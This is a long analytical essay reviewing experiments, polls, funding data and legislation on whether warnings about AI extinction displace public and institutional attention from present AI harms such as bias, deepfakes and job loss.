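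In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts also divided 100 points, but they spread them over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how uncertain they were about a risk. They could therefore rate one risk as more severe without lowering their ratings of the others.

The list of options would affect the results, because people often spread money fairly evenly across the options they are given. A list with six present harms and two catastrophes would favour present harms in every group, which would distort the averages more than the differences between groups. Hypothetical money is also easy to give away, so researchers could pick one participant at random and donate a real sum to charities according to that person's choices.

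The experiment needn't be very large. If the points given to present harms had a standard deviation of 20, about 700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three points. The Zurich team had about 1,200 per group in Study 3. Detecting a fall of one point would take more than 6,000 per group, but a warning that moved only 1% of the points would distract people only slightly.

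## Whether catastrophic-risk messages change support for regulation

Warnings about AI catastrophe seem to make people more willing to regulate AI, although the direct evidence comes mainly from one fairly small experiment. The distraction hypothesis predicts that these warnings reduce support for rules on bias, deepfakes or job loss, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. Other messages about AI have tended to change people's views on policy much less than their beliefs about the technology, so a single warning would probably have only a small effect on support for those rules.

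### Three kinds of support

Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI may be thinking of a law against deepfakes, a limit on superintelligent systems or nothing in particular. Researchers who want to test for distraction need to separate at least three things:

| Support for | Examples | What the distraction hypothesis predicts after a catastrophe warning |
|---|---|---|
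| Regulating AI in general | A federal AI agency | Nothing definite |
| Rules on present harms | Bias audits, protection for workers, laws against deepfakes | A fall |
| Rules on catastrophe | Pauses in development, licences, tests of the most capable models | No fall, and probably a rise |

If researchers average support for different regulations, they can hide a fall in support for one of them. Suppose a warning raises support for licensing the most capable models from 60% to 68% but lowers support for bias audits from 70% to 66%. The average rises from 65% to 67%, so researchers who reported only the average would conclude that warnings increase support for regulation, although critics would be right that they reduce support for bias audits. A general question about AI regulation has the same weakness, because a person may support regulation both before and after reading about extinction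 but have a different law in mind afterwards.

Some rules belong to more than one category. A law could require companies to test models before release for discrimination, for whether they help people make bioweapons, or for both, so the survey question has to specify what the tests are for.

Swoboda and colleagues argued that frightened people tend to want more regulation, by which they meant regulation in general. Survey data fit that argument. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, and those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation. When respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, those that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage. This preference was stronger among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable.

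Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals, not how dangerous respondents thought AI was. A generally cautious person might both fear AI and want rules for it, without the fear causing the support. The proposals also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so a preference for "safety" did not mean that respondents cared more about preventing extinction than about preventing bias.

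### The petition and governance questions in the Zurich studies

Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could help show whether catastrophic-risk messages change support for regulation. In Studies 1 and 2, they measured whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed one. In Study 2, they also measured support for AI governance and policies. They dropped all three measures from Study 3. The article lists these outcomes but gives no results for them, so the results would have to come from its supplementary appendix or the public data.

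The governance measure is the most interesting because the existential-risk headlines in Study 2 also lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points. A drop in the same participants' support for rules on those harms would be the strongest experimental evidence so far for the distraction hypothesis. If their support stayed the same, the fall in perceived impact would matter much less, since critics care about public concern largely because they expect it to affect policy.

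Study 2 had about 750 people in each group, which was probably enough to detect a moderate fall in support for rules on present harms, but only if it measured support for those rules separately.

The petition is harder to interpret because "responsible AI development" could appeal both to people who worry about biased software and to people who worry about extinction. A warning could therefore change people's reasons for signing without changing the number of signatures. A clear fall in signatures would still suggest that warnings make people less willing to take any action on AI.

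### Warnings that frighten and warnings that offer hope

The most direct test of whether catastrophe warnings change support for regulation is an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The researcher randomly assigned them to a control group or to read one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

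Participants then said whether they would support a federal agency that regulates AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was significantly higher in all three groups that read an article than in the control group. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance.

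The researcher also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, and the fearful article had the largest effect on support for it. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support a pause, while people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. That makes sense, since someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want them to stop. Support for the agency seemed to depend even more on believing that regulation would work than on fear.

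These explanations are less certain than the effects of the articles. The researcher randomly assigned articles, not emotions, and people who already favoured regulation may have found the articles more frightening or more credible. The study also used only one article of each type, so something other than tone could have made the difference. The researcher called the work highly imperfect and admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

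Even so, the result counts against the idea that talk of extinction makes people give up on regulating AI. It doesn't show whether the warnings displace support for rules on present harms, because the questions didn't cover those rules. A new agency might well deal with both kinds of risk, in which case the warnings could have helped people who want action on bias. But participants might equally have imagined one that only tests for bioweapons.

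A much shorter warning had a smaller effect on a related question, whether people support developing AI. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues showed some participants one sentence saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Support was 55% in that group, compared with 58% among people who saw no such message. The sentence also mentioned milder harms, so the difference can't be attributed to the extinction warning alone.

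### What messages about other AI harms did

Several larger experiments used messages about job loss, the environment or AI's risks in general. They show how much a message about an AI harm can change views on policy, which helps in judging how much catastrophe warnings could reduce concern about present harms. They can't show whether the warnings have that effect.

In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI, followed for some by one of two mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article praised AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but described errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The negative article raised the importance people attached to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.008, confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.37).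 It had a much larger effect on beliefs about what AI would do to people's lives, making them 0.80 points more negative. The positive article did not significantly reduce support for regulation.

The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but had no equivalent rule for the control group. This flaw could have affected the estimate, because careful readers may differ from hurried ones in how much they value regulation. It probably does not fully explain the estimate, since the researchers applied the same rule to readers of the positive article, whose support for regulation did not differ significantly from the control group's.

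Messages about AI's environmental impact had a similarly modest effect on support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to a text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, from either a scientist or a journalist. The negative texts lowered belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The increase in support had a p-value of 0.027 in a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. In the more usual two-sided test, the p-value would be about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

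Brodeur and colleagues measured support for a specific type of rule addressing the same harm as the message. Messages should influence this kind of support most easily, yet it changed by less than 3% of the scale's length. The negative texts also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, which is weak evidence that reading about a present harm can raise wider fears.

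### Political speeches and real petitions

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested political messages and gave people a chance to act on them. The 11,418 participants, recruited in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, read either a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI or no statement. The statement had three versions, none of which mentioned human extinction. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

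In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But each statement also promised policies to match its forecast, so some participants may have been responding to the promised protection for workers rather than to the bad news about jobs.

The pattern was different for particular policies. All three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education, by similar amounts, though not all of these increases were significant at the usual level. Merely reading a politician's views on AI may therefore make people favour more policies in general. The main exception was a tax on robots, which people supported more after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. The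 researchers found a clear effect on demand for "intervention" but could infer little from it about which interventions people wanted, so general questions aren't enough.

Participants could also say they would sign one of three Change.org petitions whose texts matched the statements. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign any petition by 3.0 and 3.5 points.

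At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link and sign. Almost 43% had said they would, but only about 3% of the sample did. Battiston and colleagues could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the experimental results on signing cover only what people said they would do. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

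This makes it harder to infer much from an immediate change in policy support in either direction. If a catastrophe warning lowered support for bias audits by a few points for an afternoon, lawmakers would be unlikely to notice. None of these experiments tested repeated warnings.

### Forecasts of job loss

In a March 2024 experiment published in *The Journal of Politics*, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more protection from automation when it seems closer. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they assigned 2,440 American adults either to a control group or to read that "transformative AI" would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

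Worry about job loss rose modestly when the researchers combined the results for the three forecasts. The university's release is inconsistent about which forecasts raised it. It first says the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then says only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more believable. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other responses hardly changed.

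Zhang had found much the same in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). In three experiments, making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. The two papers agree even though the public knew far less about AI in 2019. But both tested mainly policies to help workers, and people who dislike government benefits might respond differently to a proposal to license powerful models.

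A newer trial on jobs, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, may add to this. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered it at Cornell University with a planned sample of 1,500. Participants would watch one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic idea. They would then answer questions that include an index of support for AI regulation. The researchers planned to run the trial in June 2026, but its registry entry listed no results or papers in late October.

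### Why views on policy can lag behind concern

In the two experiments that measured beliefs about AI's harms and support for regulation on comparable scales, support changed about a fifth to a quarter as much as beliefs did. The changes in support and beliefs were 5.4 and 29.4 for the environmental texts, and 0.21 and 0.80 for the negative news article. The one sign of displacement in Zurich was a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms. As a rough illustration, if the same ratios applied there, support for rules on those harms would fall by about 0.08 to 0.11 points on a ten-point scale.

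With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, researchers would need roughly 8,000 to 15,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small. A typical experiment could easily miss it, but few people would consider a fall of that size a serious distraction. The calculation is only a guide, because a message can also change policy views without changing beliefs about harm, for example by changing people's priorities.

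People also need to believe a policy would help before they support it. Someone can come to fear AI and still oppose a new agency because they expect it to be useless or captured by the industry. This would explain why perceived effectiveness mattered so much to support for the agency in the experiment with fearful and hopeful articles.

Two experiments on other subjects show that the effect of concern on policy support can be hard to predict. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment (1,007 participants), the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other (894 participants), it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the problem feel closer by similar amounts,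 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively, but support for relevant policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

One likely reason is that more people already had settled opinions about science funding. In that experiment, policy views changed among participants who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. If the same is true of AI, warnings may have influenced policy views more in 2023, when the debate was new to most people, than they do now. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed the policy questions between the experiments, from two items to seven, so better measurement could explain part of the difference.

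A message that stirs emotion may not change policy views. In the climate experiment reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), messages from imagined people in 2050 increased readers' empathy with future people but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. Fear of extinction could similarly leave people's views on AI regulation unchanged.

Party loyalty is probably less important in fixing people's views on AI regulation than on many other policies. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between political ideology and support for regulating AI, and American polls show small differences between the parties on most questions about AI safety.

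### When support is already high

A *ceiling effect* occurs when answers are so close to the top of a scale that a message has little room to raise them. This is a problem for research on AI regulation because support is already high. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely American voters, found that 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, while 8% preferred no regulation. The question mentioned extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. In the same poll, 86% supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

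If 78% of people already support such standards, a warning can raise support by at most 22 percentage points. Most of any increase would have to come from the 14% who chose neither option, since committed opponents are harder to persuade. A rise of two or three points could therefore mean that the warning won over a fairly large share of the people open to persuasion.

If catastrophe warnings displace concern about present harms, support for policies addressing those harms should fall, and high initial support leaves plenty of room for that. Suppose 80% of people support bias audits and a catastrophe warning makes no difference. A ceiling effect could explain why support didn't rise, but it couldn't easily explain why it didn't fall. A null result is therefore more informative about distraction than about whether warnings increase support for regulation.

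A rating scale can hide a drop in support among people who feel more strongly than its top answer allows. Someone who would answer 12 on a scale that ends at 10 might fall to 10.5 and still answer 10. Yes-or-no questions are worse, because a passionate supporter can become a lukewarm one without changing their answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to sliders from 0 to 100 for their satellite experiment to leave more room at the top.

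However, a ceiling can't explain every small effect. In the environmental experiment, the control group's support averaged 41.65 on a scale that went up to 100. That left plenty of room for an increase, but the negative texts raised support by only 5.4 points.

High support also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, tried eight ways of asking about federal oversight and found support ranging from 59% to 78%. It also found that 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. That 19-point difference, which involved no message, is nearly three times the effect of the pessimistic political statement.

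The same poll shows that support for a pause or a ban depends on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Someone can sincerely support a ban in one question and reject it in the other, so researchers comparing the effects of two messages have to give both groups exactly the same alternatives.

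Asking about trade-offs should reduce the ceiling problem, because people support a rule less automatically when they have to give something up. Support can still be high, though. Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and they generally favoured rules on safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. To detect displacement, researchers would instead have to ask whether people support a rule on catastrophe even if it delays a rule on present harms.

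### The missing comparison

The experiments on AI messages can be sorted by whether they warned of catastrophe and which rules they asked about:

| Experiment | Catastrophe warning | Rules on present harms | Rules on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 2 | Yes | Depends on the policy items | Depends on the policy items |
| Fearful and hopeful articles | Yes | No | Six-month pause |
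| News articles on benefits or risks | No | No, only regulation in general | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | No | Environmental rules for AI companies | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | No | Robot tax, constraints on big tech, training | No |
| Job-loss forecasts described by UC Merced | No | Retraining, basic income, limits on automation | No |

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American communications research organisation, describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants either read a short message about bias in AI, such as a warning that AI can amplify society's biases, or went straight to the questions. The researchers measured support for policies to prevent AI from causing harm, on scales from 0 to 100. They tested messages about present harms but no catastrophe warnings, so they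 could learn which messages build support for action on bias but not whether talk of extinction reduces it.

These surveys are also useful as a baseline, because their fieldwork ended two months before the public statement on extinction in May 2023. Asking a similar sample the same questions now would show whether support for rules on AI bias has fallen since the warnings became common. Too much else has changed for this to prove cause and effect, but a large fall would give the critics some support, while stable or rising support would be hard to reconcile with strong displacement.

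The closest published attempt at a direct comparison seems to be a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, described in the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction also ranked low in the Seismic message test.

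The post does not break down the signatures by message. Even if it did, a petition for AI regulation in general couldn't show whether readers of the extinction message had become less interested in rules on present harms. The extinction message's low score on the index doesn't show this either, for the same reason as in the Seismic test.

No experiment has tested catastrophe and present-harm messages side by side and measured support for rules addressing each. Such an experiment could use the same texts as the budget experiment, with a single group reading both messages, for four groups in all. Participants would then say how much they support specific rules, such as bias audits, a deepfake law, a licence for the most capable models and a pause in training them.

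Two comparisons would matter most. If people who read only about extinction support bias audits less than people who read something unrelated, the warning has reduced support for audits. If people who read about both extinction and bias support audits less than people who read only about bias, the warning has weakened a message that campaigners on present harms might use. The effects could differ, because a warning might have little effect on someone who hasn't been thinking about bias but make bias seem minor to someone who has just read about it.

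If 75% of people support bias audits to begin with, about 1,900 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of four percentage points. The experiment would need about 7,700 participants in total, fewer than the three Zurich studies combined. It could end by asking participants which bill a legislature should take up first if it has time for only one.

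## News coverage, funding and legislation outside the experiments

Warnings about AI catastrophe could take news space, money and lawmakers' time away from present harms even if nobody became less concerned about those harms. There has been little sign of this on a large scale since 2023. Lawmakers have continued to act on deepfakes, chatbots and other present harms, and two large foundations gave three groups that work on such harms about as much in 2023 as in 2021. But nearly all of this evidence comes from comparisons of before and after the warnings, so it can't rule out that work on present harms would have grown faster without the warnings.

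### Displacement without a change of mind

If a legislative committee has ten hearing days left before the summer, each day it spends on superintelligence is a day it can't spend on deepfakes. Its members may still care about deepfakes as much as ever. The finite pool of attention here belongs to the institution rather than to a person, so a survey of the members' concerns wouldn't detect the tradeoff.

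Some resources are more fixed than others. A foundation's budget is fixed for the year, but new donors can bring in money that would otherwise have gone to causes unrelated to AI. Front-page space in newspapers is limited, but editors can make room for an AI story by dropping sport or foreign news instead of another AI story. Expert time may be the tightest constraint, because few people know both AI and the law well, and training more of them takes years.

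| Resource | Data that would show displacement | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| News space | Number of stories about each present harm | Similar warnings that got more or less coverage because of unrelated news |
| Grant money | Each funder's yearly grants for work on present harms | Similar funders that did and did not take up catastrophic risk |
| Expert time | Papers, testimony and consultation responses by the same people over several years | Similar experts whose employers did not move into catastrophic risk |
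| Legislative calendars | Hearing days, votes and laws on each harm | Similar legislatures that did and did not take up a bill on catastrophe |

Counting stories on present harms is a better way to check whether catastrophe warnings displace them than measuring their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 90 stories on present harms and 10 on catastrophe one year, then 120 and 80 the next. The share about present harms falls from 90% to 60%, but readers get a third more stories about them. Whether the warnings displaced any depends on how many the paper would have run without them. If it would have run 150, the warnings displaced 30. If it would have run only 100, the warnings added 20 because the extinction stories got editors interested in AI.

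Nobody can observe that number, and nobody assigns public debates at random, so researchers have to estimate it from comparisons. A warning that comes out on the day of an earthquake will get less coverage than a similar one on a quiet day, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Researchers could then count stories about bias and job loss over the following weeks. (On the day itself, the earthquake would push those out too.)

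Legislatures are harder to compare. A state that considers a bill on AI catastrophe is probably more willing than others to regulate AI, and would pass more laws on deepfakes anyway. States that did more about catastrophe would then also do more about present harms, even if work on one took time from the other.

### The critics' case about institutions

Critics have a stronger argument about institutions than about individuals. One version concerns the gap between the harms researchers document and those governments discuss. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT and sorted the harms into 14 categories. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. Yet they write that two of the most influential international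 initiatives, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, gave priority to technical safety and catastrophic risk. They add that AI disproportionately harms marginalised communities, which are also underrepresented in decisions about it. These communities are therefore poorly placed to correct an agenda that leaves out their problems.

They analysed academic papers but not governance documents, so they measured only one side of this gap. The agenda of the UK summit in November 2023 does support them, though. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and automation. That division of labour is sensible only if those other processes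 work.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, emphasises funding and access to policymakers. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It also describes an Open Philanthropy-funded fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

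The fellowship shows that a funder worried about catastrophe had access to an important office, but it doesn't show what the adviser changed. Finding that out would require comparing what Heinrich's office worked on with the work of similar offices that had no such fellow. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for recommending global health programmes, so the $336 million might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. In that case, it took nothing from research on biased software.

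Loi and colleagues also have a more fundamental objection, which concerns how some people who worry about extinction set priorities:

1. They estimate the probability of extinction, say 1%.
2. They multiply it by the value of everyone who could ever live.
3. The product is so large that no harm confined to the present can compete with it.

Loi and colleagues accept that work on present AI harms and work on extinction risk could in theory inform each other. They think this becomes impossible when the people in charge always put extinction first, because no amount of evidence about present harms would change their priorities. This differs from the usual complaint about limited resources, because a funder with that priority may not spend a bigger budget on anything else.

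The argument is a valid objection to a funder or official who applies the calculation strictly, but many people who worry about extinction don't need the calculation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone who believes that has enough reason to act just to protect people alive today. Legislatures also include people with many different priorities, and they don't use such calculations to allocate hearing days.

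Narratives about AI might draw attention away from present harms even without a fixed budget, by making some policies seem natural and others unthinkable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: an essay on extinction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). People who see superintelligence as a threat tend to favour expert-led control and international coordination, while DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse a harmful system. An official who has heard only the superintelligence narrative may never consider giving communities that power.

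This is plausible, but Oldenburg and Papyshev used one text for each camp and did not measure government decisions. They also give a counterexample, saying that scholars who study present harms have informed the European Union's AI Act, which they describe as focused on those harms. However, the Act also has rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", so it doesn't deal only with present harms. Their third camp, the accelerationists, opposes regulation of either kind, which may make it a more serious obstacle to rules on bias than people who warn of extinction.

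Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to take extinction seriously, but a point they make in the Seismic message test gives the critics some support. They write that when voters don't consider an issue very important, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment in their surveys. If they are right, experiments that show no change in public concern are only modestly reassuring, because the public isn't setting the agenda.

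### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

The broadest review of whether warnings about AI catastrophe had displaced attention to present harms dates from the end of 2023. It covered policy, online searches, social media followings, funding and the history of environmentalism. The reviewer, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, complained that both sides had made confident claims without looking at any data.

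The main evidence on policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the most important Western AI policy since the warnings began that spring. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive", although that same month she had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources and legislative attention. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns.

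Introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time, so the bills are weaker evidence than the order. The order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That change of government probably affected rules on present harms more than any competition from warnings about extinction did.

The funding data were mixed. The reviewer listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three groups, and concluded that such organisations did not seem to have more trouble raising money than before. Adding up the listed grants gives a less cheerful picture:

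| New grants, in millions of dollars | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.57 | 1.83 |
| AI for the People | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| *Total* | *3.07* | *3.28* |

One group gained a lot, the other two got smaller new grants, and the total hardly changed. Some grants from 2021 were still running in 2023, so the groups' yearly income may have moved differently. Support from these two funders did not collapse, but interest in AI grew rapidly between 2021 and 2023, and one might have expected funding for critical work to grow with it. Some of the growth may have come later. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

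The reviewer also acknowledged that foundations can take months to approve a grant. Some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the warnings.

Well-known AI critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring 2023 coverage of AI extinction warnings, with sudden jumps for Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal. This is evidence of attention to the critics, but not necessarily to the harms they study. Journalists who cover a warning often want someone to disagree with it, so a critic can become better known for dismissing the risk of extinction than for her research on bias.

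Environmentalism was the weakest of the five comparisons, and the reviewer was unsure which side it favoured. People rarely complain that climate change distracts from older environmental problems, but air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide and arguably gets too little attention. Over the past decade, exposure to it has fallen in richer countries and remained very high in poorer ones. This pattern could have occurred whether or not climate change was a distraction.

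### What people searched for

The reviewer's most quantitative evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. In the raw data, interest in most present harms and in the people who study them was higher after the extinction coverage than before. But interest in AI of every kind was rising, so the reviewer built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. It covered 14 topics, including these five:

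| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Raw change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

All the figures are in standard deviations. An effect of −0.3 means that when interest in extinction was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was 0.3 standard deviations lower than the model would otherwise have predicted.

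The interval included zero for ten of the 14 topics. The reviewer named copyright as the one possible case of distraction, but the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero. The two clear increases are for a critic and a campaign group, and the two clear decreases are for subjects. That would fit the idea that extinction stories bring critics publicity without bringing readers to their subjects. However, two decreases out of 14 are weak evidence of a pattern, the estimate for algorithmic bias is an increase, and most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

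The model assumes that no other hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which the reviewer conceded was false. For example, a new chatbot release could lead some people to look up extinction and others to look up bias. Both kinds of search would then rise together even if each was taking attention from the other.

Trippenbach and colleagues looked at searches over a longer period, from August 2021 to September 2025. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and barely rose around the UK summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" had also jumped in April 2023 and October 2024, after earlier deaths.

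Google Trends scales searches to the highest point on the chart, so "near zero" means low compared with the huge peak for "AI suicide". A modest rise in searches for regulation in May 2023 might not show at that scale. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data limited and warn that search patterns are volatile.

Still, the pattern gives little support to the hope that extinction warnings will make the public demand regulation. It is also hard to reconcile with the criticism that those warnings have used up the public's attention, because a story about a present harm attracted attention easily after more than two years of them. Searches for "AI extinction" also had a small peak in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide coverage. If they are right, coverage of a present harm briefly increased interest in catastrophe instead of displacing it.

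### When one campaign helps the other

Narayanan dropped his worry about advocacy coalitions because, he wrote, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had benefited from each other in many cases since the Biden order, despite their general unwillingness to work together. For instance, campaigners on bias and on extinction may both want independent audits, and a lawmaker who hears the same request from both has more reason to grant it.

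Trippenbach and colleagues describe how this could work after a tragedy like Raine's, though they have not observed it. Lawmakers who want to prevent chatbots from encouraging suicide might require companies to test models before release, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. The same rules and inspectors could later help with catastrophic risks. But lawmakers might instead only set age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about bioweapons.

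Recent laws show that legislatures can address present AI harms and catastrophic risks at the same time. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. That autumn California's governor signed two AI laws within about two weeks. One requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and the other requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California might still have passed more laws on present harms if the catastrophic-risk bill had never existed.

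A full count of AI laws by the harm they address would help, but many laws are hard to classify. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a list of risk types in which "dangerous capabilities" covers weapons development, hacking and mass persuasion, whether the cause is a malicious person or a misaligned system. A rule against AI-generated propaganda could fit there or under misinformation. "Lack of transparency" is a separate type, and a law that addresses it could serve both people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe. If researchers had to assign each law to one category, their choices could change how much displacement they found.

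Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint, that the politics of present harms has damaged their cause. They say the Trump administration and many members of Congress came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias and stopped listening to anyone who used it. A related complaint is that narrow fixes for present problems draw money and talent away from research on controlling much more capable systems.

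The complaint about the word "safety" may be partly right, but President Trump has given another reason for his position. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when he was asked about extinction on 11 September 2026, he said he had no such concerns and worried about America failing to "win AI". Soon afterwards he was calling fears of extinction a hoax. Someone who holds that view would probably reject a slowdown regardless of what campaigners on bias had done.

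### The surge of September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 look like a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that exposes people to something suddenly enough for its effects to be seen. Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September surprised the public, and within days Hubinger had given his estimate and the heads of several leading AI companies had backed slower development. If warnings displace concern about present harms, worry about job loss, misinformation or bias should have fallen, or at least stopped rising.

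Worry about jobs was already high and growing. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The increase was largest among the youngest adults, from 62% to 75%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) also reported rising worry about job loss in a June survey. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In Britain, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) found that six in ten people expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

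The polls taken just after the resignation are mostly about AI risk in general. Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and 48% wanted to pause development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a week later that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

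Even the effect on fear of extinction is uncertain. The two surveys that SmarterArticles treats as proof that belief rose used different questions. In October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The later 63% includes 26 points from people who saw a "moderate" risk, and someone can see a moderate risk of an outcome without thinking it likely. Without them, the figure is 37%, and belief would appear to have fallen.

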